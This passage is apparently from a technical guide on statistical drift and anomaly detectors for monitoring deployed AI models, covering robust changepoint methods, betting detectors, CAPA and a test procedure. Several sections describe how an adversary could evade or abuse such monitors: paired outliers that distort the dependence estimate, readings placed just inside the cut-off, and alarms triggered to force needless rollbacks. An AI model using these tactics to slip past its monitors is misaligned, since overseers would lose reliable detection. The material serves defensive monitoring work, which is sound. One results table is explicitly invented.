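"Robust" in both titles means that changepoints do not distort the estimate of the dependence. The segmentation still uses squared error, and removing the dependence makes it more sensitive to spikes. At φ = 0.5, a spike of 6 becomes 6 followed by −3, so it disturbs two values. Removing the dependence also shrinks the remaining noise. Relative to that noise, the 520-word batch from the first section has a squared-error loss of 60 at φ = 0.5 and 164 at φ = 0.8, up from 36 in an independent stream.

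Outliers can also distort φ̂, depending on how they are arranged. Scattered extreme outliers inflate both medians by about the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. An adversary can change the ratio more by placing outliers in matched pairs. The difference within a pair is zero, which pulls the lower median down, while every longer difference that involves the pair is large. If a tenth of the baseline consists of such pairs, an independent stream gives a φ̂ of about 0.5. An operator who trusted this estimate would triple the threshold, and a shift of 1σ would take 58 readings to detect instead of 19.

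### DeCAFS: a level that wanders

Some streams have a level that moves a little all the time, as the mix of users and topics changes. DeCAFS, the method of Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, allows for such movement as well as for autocorrelated noise. It chooses levels μₜ to minimise the sum, over all readings, of

min{(μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²/σ_η², β} + [(yₜ − μₜ) − φ(yₜ₋₁ − μₜ₋₁)]²/σ_ν².

Here σ_η is the typical size of the level's small movements and σ_ν is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. The first part applies a loss shaped like the biweight to movements of the level. A small movement adds its squared size to the loss, while any larger movement adds β and counts as a changepoint. The second part is the squared error left after removing the dependence on the previous reading.

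Earlier algorithms cannot minimise this sum exactly, because the noise in the last reading before a changepoint affects the first reading after it, so the sum cannot be split into a separate term for each segment. DeCAFS avoids this problem by storing a curve of the lowest sum for every possible current level, as R-FPOP does, and updating the whole curve at each reading.

DeCAFS estimates the three unknown quantities from the variance of differences between readings 1 to 15 steps apart, which it measures using median absolute deviations. Autocorrelated noise makes this variance rise with distance and then level off. With φ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the variance is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and it approaches 2. A wandering level makes the variance keep rising in a straight line. The two effects are hard to separate when the level wanders a lot, because strong autocorrelation around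 a fixed level produces very similar data.

In simulations by Romano and colleagues, squared error with a raised penalty did surprisingly well until φ passed about 0.5. Above that, DeCAFS was the most accurate method, except on streams with no change, where Chakar and colleagues' method gave fewer false alarms. On the borehole record, a standard method that assumes independence reported far too many changes. Raising the penalty reduced the number, but it was still too high. DeCAFS gave a much more reasonable result with its default settings, although the team had removed the outliers first.

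Letting the level wander is convenient, but it can hide gradual drift. With β = 18.2, a step counts as a changepoint only if it exceeds about 4.3σ_η. A model that gets slightly worse every day might never take a step that large, and DeCAFS would then track the decline without reporting a changepoint. Romano and colleagues also show that, when the level wanders, lengthening the segments on either side of a change eventually stops adding evidence for it. Operators using DeCAFS should therefore also compare its fitted level with the original baseline and raise an alarm if the gap becomes too large.

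### Outliers and dependence together

Romano and colleagues suggest replacing the squared error in DeCAFS with the biweight loss, but they do not test this version. A simpler combination is to subtract φ̂yₜ₋₁ from each reading, as Chakar and colleagues do, and run R-FOCuS on the result. This looks promising because a spike leaves two outliers of opposite sign, which cannot be mistaken for a new level. The minimum segment length also prevents the odd value right after a real jump from forming its own segment.

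If K and the threshold are set from the noise left after removing the dependence, a very large shift would trigger an alarm at the fourth reading, whether φ is 0.5 or 0.8. With the raised threshold, the alarm takes 7 readings when φ is 0.5 and 21 when it is 0.8. A 1σ shift would take about as long to detect under either approach, because removing the dependence shrinks a lasting shift more than it shrinks the noise. Four matching outliers in a row would also trigger an alarm, so bursts remain a problem. An operator should test the combination on clean replays with planted bursts before relying on it.

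*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on data that are both dependent and contaminated, but the detector looks for a different kind of change. It tracks several streams at once and models each set of readings as a matrix times the previous set, plus noise. It detects changes in that matrix, which describes how the streams influence one another over time. This can reveal faults that don't change any stream's average. For example, an agent's failed tool calls might normally lead to shorter responses in the next hour but, after a fault, lead to longer ones.

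At each reading, CHASM works as follows:

1. Update a least-squares estimate of the matrix, giving less weight to old readings if the operator wishes.
2. Calculate the matrix's largest eigenvalues, which describe how quickly disturbances fade and whether they oscillate.
3. Match each eigenvalue with its predecessor, because software may return them in a different order every time.
4. Average the recent movements of the eigenvalues, and raise an alarm when the average moves unusually far from its normal value.

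The contamination test used pairs of streams, each 400 readings long, with one change. Between 0% and 40% of the noise terms came from a distribution with three times the usual standard deviation. CHASM's F1 score across these shares was 0.73, slightly below its 0.75 with purely normal noise. The best of six rival methods scored 0.62. For all the scores, the team used the true changepoints to pick the best settings from a grid.

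These outliers were random and fairly mild. They also entered through the noise, so they affected later readings as ordinary disturbances do. When a scoring script crashes, by contrast, the zero it records has no effect on what the model does next. CHASM does not cap the loss, and its least-squares estimate gives extreme readings full weight. The results therefore provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, and CHASM is no substitute for a detector of shifts in level.

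### Conversations that decline from the first turn

Dependence can also leave a monitor without a baseline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track budgets, stock levels and similar records over 100-turn conversations, with one question per turn and an exact answer to each. The models answered about 60% of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5 and about 10% from turn 21 onwards. Accuracy collapsed even in conversations whose questions stayed equally easy. When the model saw a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript, its accuracy on those easy conversations stayed above 80%.

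The decline started at the first turn, so there was no period of normal behaviour to compare against. It also affected the conversations meant to supply clean data for setting thresholds. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy itself kept false alarms to 5%. Some measures that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers moved in the wrong direction. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the model would have appeared more stable on that measure.

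The correct summaries removed this decline, which left only the changes in difficulty that Şenol had scheduled. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. One reason it missed so many is that it used averages over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. A later version without this delay detected 14 of the 18 changes in Llama, but it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no change, compared with none of 12 on GPT-4o-mini. The detector therefore needs to be recalibrated for each new model, even if the task stays the same.

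Moving averages also create dependence, even when the turns themselves are independent. Two successive 20-turn averages share 19 turns, so the mean of a long series of these averages has about 20 times the variance it would have if the averages were independent.

The three models are well behind the current frontier. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the hardest questions for the test to measure any decline, so the collapse may be much milder in current models. Statistical power is too low whichever model is monitored. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor of one 100-turn conversation detected a drop in accuracy 80% of the time only when the drop was about 0.5. Pooling six conversations at the same turn lowered the required drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 lowered it to 0.1.

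Pooling also largely removes the dependence between readings, provided each reading comes from new conversations. An operator could average accuracy at turn 30 over today's conversations and compare it with the turn-30 average from last month. Averaging across different turns is risky because a change in the mix of turns can look like drift. If accuracy is 0.6 on early turns and 0.1 on late ones, raising the share of late turns from 20% to 30% lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.45, even though the model hasn't changed.

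### Detection by betting

A newer family of detectors replaces independence with a weaker condition. Imagine a gambler who bets, before each reading, that it will look different from the baseline. Using only earlier readings, the gambler chooses a score f for the next reading and a fraction λ that sets the size of the bet (here λ is not a threshold). The return is

rₜ = f(yₜ) − (the expected value of f(yₜ), given the past, if nothing has changed),

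and the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λrₜ. While nothing has changed, the expected return is zero whatever has happened before, so no strategy makes money on average. After a change, a good strategy does.

To allow for a change at any time, the gambler receives one new unit of money before each reading. The total is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), starting from M₀ = 0,

and the alarm goes off when Mₜ reaches a target N. If nothing has changed, the expected total grows by at most one unit per reading. The expected total at the alarm therefore cannot exceed the expected number of readings before it. As the total at the alarm is at least N, the average run length is at least N too.

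Suppose a model normally fails 20% of its tests, f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is 0.5. A failure multiplies the money by 1.4 and a pass multiplies it by 0.9, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the failure rate rises to 40%, the money grows by about 7% per test, and one unit reaches a target of 8,760 in about 127 tests.

Readings can depend on earlier ones, but the operator must know the dependence well enough to calculate each reading's expected value given the past. Suppose failures cluster, so that the failure rate is 36% after a failure and 16% after a pass, which still gives 20% overall. If the operator subtracts 0.2 from every reading, a gambler who bets only after failures earns 0.16 per unit staked on average, and the monitor will raise false alarms. To make the game fair, the operator must subtract 0.36 after a failure and 0.16 after a pass.

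*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text and images, where nobody knows in advance what kind of change to look for. Its betting strategy keeps learning. One version trains a classifier to separate recent items from older ones. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and bets on those whose answers seem to have shifted.

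To estimate the expected value, they average f over a calibration set of items collected while nothing had changed. This average does not depend on earlier readings, so their theorem still assumes independent readings, and holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. The average run length was close to or above its target with as few as 30 calibration items.

A small calibration set can still be a poor basis for a particular monitor. In the pass/fail example, 30 calibration tests estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 7 points. About one operator in six will underestimate the rate by at least that much, and the fixed bet above would then raise a false alarm within about 600 tests instead of 8,760. With 500 calibration tests, the standard error is smaller, and the gambler's money would still tend to shrink if an operator underestimated the rate by one standard error.

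The adaptive gamblers detected changes faster than fixed monitors in restaurant reviews, in most comparisons on bird photographs, and in clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at a hospital. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known model update. On the notes, the classifier was faster than the language model's questions, but the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful. The answers showed that doctors had become less likely to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material, which matched what the doctors reported.

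Zhou and colleagues limit the size of each bet, so one reading can at most double the money. Starting from zero, it takes at least 13 readings to reach 8,760. This works like a cap, but it does not protect against a steady share of corrupted readings, which makes the average return positive. *E-detectors* (2022), which set out the general framework, explains that a detector for shifts in the mean of heavy-tailed data can use bets that stay fair when an adversary corrupts some of the readings. The detector's limit on false alarms then still holds.

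The adjustment is simple for pass/fail readings. If the uncorrupted failure rate is at most 20% whatever has happened before, and an adversary can corrupt each reading with probability at most 2.9%, the chance of a recorded failure is at most 0.971 × 0.2 + 0.029 = 22.3%. An operator who subtracts 0.223 instead of 0.2 keeps the guarantee, even against an adversary who reacts to every earlier reading. If the true rate rises to 40% and the adversary turns every corrupted reading into a pass, detection takes about 165 tests instead of 127. An adversary who can choose which readings to corrupt could still break the guarantee by supplying 20 failures in a row.

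## Testing the monitor and reviewing the readings it discards

A bounded loss treats all readings beyond the cut-off alike, even though one of them may record the most important event in the stream. Suppose an operator rates each of an agent's sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings normally average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In one session the agent deletes a customer's files, and the session is rated 95. With K = 3σ, that session adds 9 to the biweight loss, the same amount a rating of 6 would add. If the next session is normal, R-FOCuS's statistic falls back. The detector is working correctly, because the typical level has not moved, but the operator needs to know about the session the same day.

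A monitor of typical behaviour therefore needs a separate record of capped readings, which are those more than K from the baseline level. For each one, it should store the time, the value, the responses it was based on, the account, the hardware and the product version. A fixed rule should also send the worst cases to a person immediately. In this example, any rating above 50 might qualify, regardless of the detector's statistic.

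Operators who cap raw values before averaging have to make this record before they apply the cap. If the monitor caps ratings at 10 and averages 50 sessions, the file deletion raises the batch average by 0.16. That is about 1.1 standard deviations of the batch average, so nobody would notice it.

### What twelve capped readings mean

A bell curve has 0.27% of its readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, so 1,000 readings should include about 2.7 capped ones. If readings are independent, the number of capped readings closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

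P(k capped readings) ≈ e^(−2.7) × 2.7ᵏ / k!

The probabilities for k = 12 and above add up to about 1 in 38,000. A count of eight or more would occur in about one in 150 stretches of 1,000 readings, so eight is a reasonable threshold for starting a review.

However, this calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions.

| Situation | Expected capped readings in 1,000 | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
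| Bell curve, σ estimated correctly | 2.7 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Bell curve, σ estimated 10% too low | 6.9 | 1 in 20 |
| Scoring script also returns zero for 1% of readings | 12.7 | About 6 in 10 |
| True spread has grown by half | 45.5 | Almost certain |

Reviewers should therefore take the expected count from clean history, not from the bell curve, and count a burst with a single cause as one event. A large excess may mean that K is too small, since Fearnhead and Rigaill recommend a cut-off that ordinary readings rarely exceed.

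An operator who doesn't want to wait for each block of 1,000 can record each reading as 1 if it was capped and 0 if not, and run a pass/fail detector on the results. This detector is slow. By the delay rule, it takes about 1,070 readings to detect a rise from 2.7 to 12 capped readings per 1,000 when the average run length is 10,000.

Romano, Ward and colleagues describe a package with a non-parametric detector that works similarly at several cut-offs at once. For each cut-off, it looks for a change in the proportion of readings that lie below. Taking the largest of the resulting statistics works best when only the tail has changed. In their simulated example, readings more than two standard deviations from the centre jump by 20. A biweight detector would hardly react to this, because about 95% of the readings stay the same.

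An adversary who controls 1% of the readings can add ten capped readings per 1,000, so a high count of them should prompt a review but never trigger a rollback by itself. The adversary can also hide one serious case among hundreds of odd but harmless ones, so reviewers should start with the most severe cases and group the rest by account.

An adversary can also use the opposite tactic and place readings just inside the cut-off. About 43 in 1,000 ordinary readings lie between 2σ and 3σ from the baseline. If the adversary places 5% of all readings at 2.9σ, that number roughly doubles, to 91, while the count of capped readings stays normal. Counting the readings in this band as well takes almost no extra work.

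### CAPA: single anomalies and anomalous stretches

Reviewers need to know whether capped readings are isolated or belong together. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2018), in *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies*, introduced an algorithm called CAPA (Collective And Point Anomalies) that makes this distinction. It estimates the baseline level and spread from the median and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the readings. After standardising the readings, it gives each one of three labels:

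- **Ordinary.** A reading x costs x².
- **Single anomaly.** It costs 1 + ln(x²) + β′.
- **Part of an anomalous stretch.** A stretch of m readings costs m(1 + ln s²) + β, where s² is the variance of the readings around the stretch's own average.

CAPA finds the labelling with the lowest total cost. As each reading arrives, it compares the cost of calling that reading ordinary, a single anomaly, or the end of an anomalous stretch that began earlier. The default penalties are β′ = 3 ln n for a single anomaly and β = 4 ln n for a stretch. The table uses the defaults for 1,000 readings, which are about 20.7 and 27.6.

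| Consecutive readings | All ordinary | All single anomalies | One stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 25.3 | Too short |
| 50 | 2,500 | 29.5 | Too short |
| 6, 8, 6, 8 | 200 | 102.4 | 31.6 |
| 20, 95, 40, 130, 70 | 32,825 | 149.3 | 69.3 |

The biweight method left the five scattered readings in the last row at the old level because no single new level fits them. CAPA groups them into a stretch because it fits a new spread as well as a new level, so it can detect a model that has become erratic. At these penalties, CAPA labels an isolated reading as an anomaly only beyond about five standard deviations, so a record that starts at three standard deviations is more complete.

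The rule for stretches would always count two identical readings as a stretch, because their variance is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. To prevent this, Fisch and colleagues suggest adding a small constant, set by how coarsely the readings are rounded. An operator can also require a longer minimum stretch than the default of two readings.

CAPA assumes that the stream returns to its baseline after each anomalous stretch. When it estimates the baseline from the same record, its consistency theorem covers only stretches of up to √n readings, or about 32 in a record of 1,000. If a shift lasted for most of the record, the median would move to the new level and CAPA could label the healthy period as anomalous. CAPA is therefore suited to temporary faults and cannot replace a detector of lasting changes.

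Fisch and colleagues tested CAPA on simulated streams of 5,000 readings with two or three anomalous stretches each, typically about 30 readings long. They compared it with PELT and detectors developed at Twitter and LinkedIn. CAPA generally found more of the real stretches for a given number of false detections, even without outliers, because it fits only one baseline. Adding ten outliers with a standard deviation of 10 barely affected CAPA. For small shifts in level, its average error in locating the start or end of a stretch fell from 1.79 readings to 1.72, while PELT's rose from 1.50 to 2.27.

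They also applied CAPA to the brightness of the star Kepler 1132. The method had to find brief dips caused by a passing planet and ignore isolated bad measurements. The strongest dip appeared when they assumed an orbit of 62.89 days, close to the 62.892 days astronomers had already measured.

### The online version

*Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (Fisch, Bardwell and Eckley, 2020) adapted CAPA to live streams. This version, SCAPA, uses fixed penalties, updates the baseline with every reading and limits the length of a stretch, so the computation per reading stays constant.

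The limit on length must be high enough for a real shift to reduce the cost by more than the penalty. When only the level changes, a stretch of m readings shifted by μ standard deviations reduces the cost by about mμ² on average. With a penalty of 18.2 and a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit therefore has to be above 73 readings. If it is far too low, SCAPA can take about as long to detect a real shift as to raise a false alarm.

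SCAPA may change its labels as more readings arrive. In one example with a minimum stretch of five, it labelled the first four readings after a change as single anomalies, then grouped all five as one stretch when the fifth arrived. The R package described in *anomaly* (2020) implements both versions and shows the same effect. A reviewer who closes each single anomaly as it appears could miss the start of a lasting fault, so recent cases should stay open for at least the minimum stretch length.

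In simulations where 20% of the ordinary readings were outliers, SCAPA gave fewer false alarms than a version that could not label single anomalies, especially when the outliers had heavy tails. Multiplying both penalties by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) restored the average run length almost exactly when the autocorrelation φ was no more than 0.4.

A harder test used 22,695 temperature readings, taken every five minutes from an industrial machine. The estimated autocorrelation was 0.974, so the researchers multiplied the penalties by about 76. SCAPA detected the three anomalies that an engineer had marked and no others. People familiar with the data believed that the second anomaly, a subtle problem, had caused the machine's later breakdown. SCAPA detected this problem about ten days before it detected the breakdown.

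On a deployed model, the operator should switch off SCAPA's updating and use a fixed, clean baseline.

### Evidence from language-model data

No one appears to have published a test of a biweight detector on readings from a language model. The evidence for the method comes from other data, such as borehole, DNA and server records. Şenol ran five standard detectors on language-model conversations, but none used a bounded loss.

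The closest test is in *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Huber loss to find where a document switches between human and machine writing. Software first scores each sentence for how machine-written it looks. Code, equations and very short sentences can get extreme scores, which act as outliers. The method then looks for changepoints in the scores, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

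On 2,690 documents, the Huber method reduced a standard measure of segmentation error by 17.6% compared with a weighted squared-error method, but its F1 score for finding the actual boundaries fell from 0.29 to 0.13. On four of the five groups of documents, it reported no boundaries in 82% to 95% of cases. Reporting no boundaries can lower the measured error. On one group of real collaborative texts, the Huber method's error was 0.4897, and reporting no boundaries would have given an error of 0.4893.

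The method did raise F1 from 0.44 to 0.49 on documents with only one change. In a variant that assumes the same writers return later in the document, replacing the Huber loss with squared error raised the segmentation error by only about 2%. The study does not involve monitoring a deployed model, and the Huber loss is unbounded. Still, the method's many missed boundaries show why an operator should test a robust detector on data that contains real changes and not only count its false alarms.

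### A test procedure

Before relying on a monitor, an operator can test it on the company's own readings:

1. Set aside clean history that played no part in choosing the settings. Join long blocks of consecutive readings into replays and record how long the detector runs before each false alarm.
2. Replace one reading with a spike. Try sizes from 4σ to 100σ in both directions.
3. Replace two, three, four or more consecutive readings with the same extreme value until the detector raises an alarm.
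4. From some point onwards, replace a share ε of the readings, picked at random, with moderate outliers. Try ε = 1%, 5% and 10%, at several distances on both sides of K.
5. Create a real shift by adding a constant to every reading after a chosen point, then repeat steps 2 to 4. Include outliers on the opposite side from the shift, which may mask it.

Romano, Ward and colleagues set a threshold for basketball scores by drawing past games one at a time, but doing this with an hourly stream would remove the dependence between its readings. Adding a constant, as in step 5, preserves that dependence.

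Replacing readings is realistic only if an outlier has no effect on later readings. For faults that carry over, such as a wrong answer early in a conversation, the operator should plant the fault in a test copy of the product and record the readings that follow.

If the target is one false alarm a year, the first step requires replaying about 876,000 hourly readings to get 100 false alarms, which gives the estimated average run length a standard error of about 10%. Resampling can supply that many readings, but it can't produce kinds of outlier that never occurred in the history.

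The operator should also decide in advance what counts as a successful detection. In Şenol's study, an alarm before the change counted as false, and a detection counted as successful only if it came within 33 turns after the change.

The next table shows results for R-FOCuS with K = 3σ and a threshold of 18.2σ². The predictions assume independent normal noise and a long clean record. The replay results are invented. In the last two columns, a plain number is how many readings came before an alarm.

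| Test | Requirement | Prediction | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean history | At least 8,760 readings per false alarm | 8,760 | 2,900 |
| One spike of 100σ | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Three equal outliers in a row | No alarm | Alarm at the third | Alarm at the third |
| 1% of readings at 3σ | No alarm within 1,000 readings | 19,600 | No extra alarms |
| 5% of readings at 3σ | No alarm within 1,000 readings | 790 | 760 |
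| 10% of readings at 3σ | No alarm within 1,000 readings | 200 | 190 |
| Shift of 1σ | Alarm within 24 readings | 19 | 20 |
| Shift of 1σ, then one spike | Alarm within 24 readings | 20 | 21 |
| Shift of 1σ, with 10% of readings at −2σ | Alarm within 24 readings | 41 | 43 |

If the detector raises too many false alarms on clean history, the operator can find the cause by shuffling the readings once and running the detector again. If the average run length returns to its target, dependence between readings caused the false alarms. If it doesn't, the noise estimate is probably too low or the history contains repeated outliers, which would appear in the record of capped readings.

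This monitor raised no alarm after a single spike. An alarm would have suggested a programming error or a step before the detector, such as a moving average, that spreads one reading over several.

Three equal outliers raise an alarm because of the minimum segment length that these settings impose. Raising the threshold to 27σ² would prevent this, but the 1σ shift would then take about 28 readings to detect. Lowering K to 2.4σ is better. An alarm would then require four equal outliers, and the shift would take about 22 readings to detect. However, about 16 in 1,000 ordinary readings would lie beyond the cut-off, so the operator would have to recalibrate the threshold and the expected count.

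When moderate outliers cause an alarm, changing K is an unreliable fix because an adversary can move the outliers to match the new value. It is better to limit how many readings each account can supply or to add a detector designed for a known share of corrupted readings.

**If the alarm is late when outliers oppose the shift**, the same remedies apply, and a private test stream becomes more important. If the alarm is also late without the outliers, the threshold is too high or the readings are too noisy, and the operator could run more test questions per reading.

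### Responding to an alarm

The operator should first freeze the baseline, the settings and a copy of the recent readings. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that a baseline estimated from a moving window absorbs a lasting shift once the window contains only new readings. The monitor then raises alarms no more often than before the shift. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the monitor also flags legitimate changes, so someone has to decide whether each change is acceptable.

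Next, staff should check the scoring script and test environment and read the capped responses near the estimated changepoint. If the responses show severe harm, a person can suspend the affected feature without waiting for statistical confirmation.

Otherwise, staff should confirm the change with private prompts that played no part in the alarm and have baseline results from before it. Reusing the readings that triggered the alarm would count the same chance variation twice. In the earlier example of a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, subtracting each prompt's baseline average reduced the variance to 0.05. About 480 runs then give a 90% chance of confirming the fall and a 5% chance of confirming a fall when none occurred.

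A 5% error rate may be too high if an adversary can trigger alarms. With one false alarm a year, it would cause a needless rollback about once every 20 years. With an adversary triggering an alarm every week, it would cause two or three a year. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% takes about 1,060 runs and would cut needless rollbacks under weekly attack to about one every 19 years.

Staff can use the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues developed to test cheaply whether the model itself has changed, provided they stored reference answers beforehand. If it hasn't, the cause may be the users, the tools or the software around the model. A normal result on the private prompts doesn't prove that the alarm was false, so staff should repeat the prompts under the conditions of the flagged readings, such as the same hardware, product version and idle time.

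The operator should roll back or retrain only after confirmation, and retraining also requires checking that the new data are clean. If the operator keeps the changed model, the old thresholds may no longer apply. Xie notes that guarantees calibrated before a change may have to be suspended and rebuilt. Until they are rebuilt, staff can rely on the private tests and review the live stream by hand.
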